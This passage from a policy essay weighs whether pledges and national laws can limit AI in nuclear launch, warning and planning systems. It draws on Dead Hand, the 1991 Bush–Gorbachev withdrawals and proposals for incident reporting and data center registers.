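Sceptics can reply that a pledge nobody can check changes little. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has secretly automated its launch decision. Suppose also that the rival would make the pledge 95% of the time if it had not automated the decision, and 80% of the time if it had, since it would risk little by lying. After hearing the pledge, the government should lower its estimate only to about 17%.

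The case for launch pledges is stronger on the separate question of whether governments would keep them. If a government would gain only 1 from secretly automating its launch decision and lose 40 if caught, a 2.4% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Secrecy also removes much of the benefit. An automated system can deter an attack or support a threat only if rivals know or suspect that it exists, so a state that keeps its system secret accepts the risk of an accidental launch for less benefit. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept Dead Hand largely secret, perhaps because its leaders wanted to reassure themselves that retaliation was certain.

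The sceptics are more convincing about AI in warning, intelligence and planning. Armed forces expect advantages there, and outsiders would struggle to detect a violation. A promise to keep AI out of these tasks would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system, but the temptation to cheat would be greater. Agreements to share information are more realistic. Governments could agree on definitions, compare how they test software for false alarms, or report AI accidents to each other. Each government would learn something useful even if others left things out.

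### What national law can do without a treaty

A country can reduce its own chance of starting a war by mistake without knowing what its rival is doing. In the false-alarm model by Barrett and colleagues, the risk fell even when only one country moved its submarines farther away. Limits on AI could work similarly. If a government keeps unreliable software out of its warning system, its leaders receive fewer false warnings, and the rival's citizens are safer too.

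Section 1638 is a modest start because it states a policy and leaves the Pentagon to interpret it. Congress could define human control, set tests that software must pass before it can influence a nuclear decision, require a confidential list of the AI tools in use, and make funding depend on compliance. American officials would then answer to people with the authority to inspect the system, an authority foreign inspectors are unlikely to get. But a later Congress could repeal the law, and a rival could not verify that the Pentagon was following it.

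A government sometimes shows restraint because another did so first. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service overseas and at sea. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps about a week later. The two countries took thousands of weapons out of deployment without a treaty. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and both leaders wanted its weapons in fewer and safer places, so the situation was an assurance game. Nobody verified the Soviet and Russian withdrawals, and American officials later complained that Russia had not finished them.

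National laws could cover most of the leading developers of civilian AI even if only the United States and China passed them. Each country could require companies to report serious incidents and register large data centers. A later treaty could build on the two registers. Such laws would do less about dangers that can cross borders. An attacker could order DNA from a country without mandatory screening, or download an AI model that a foreign company had released. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would also be under pressure to loosen its own rules.
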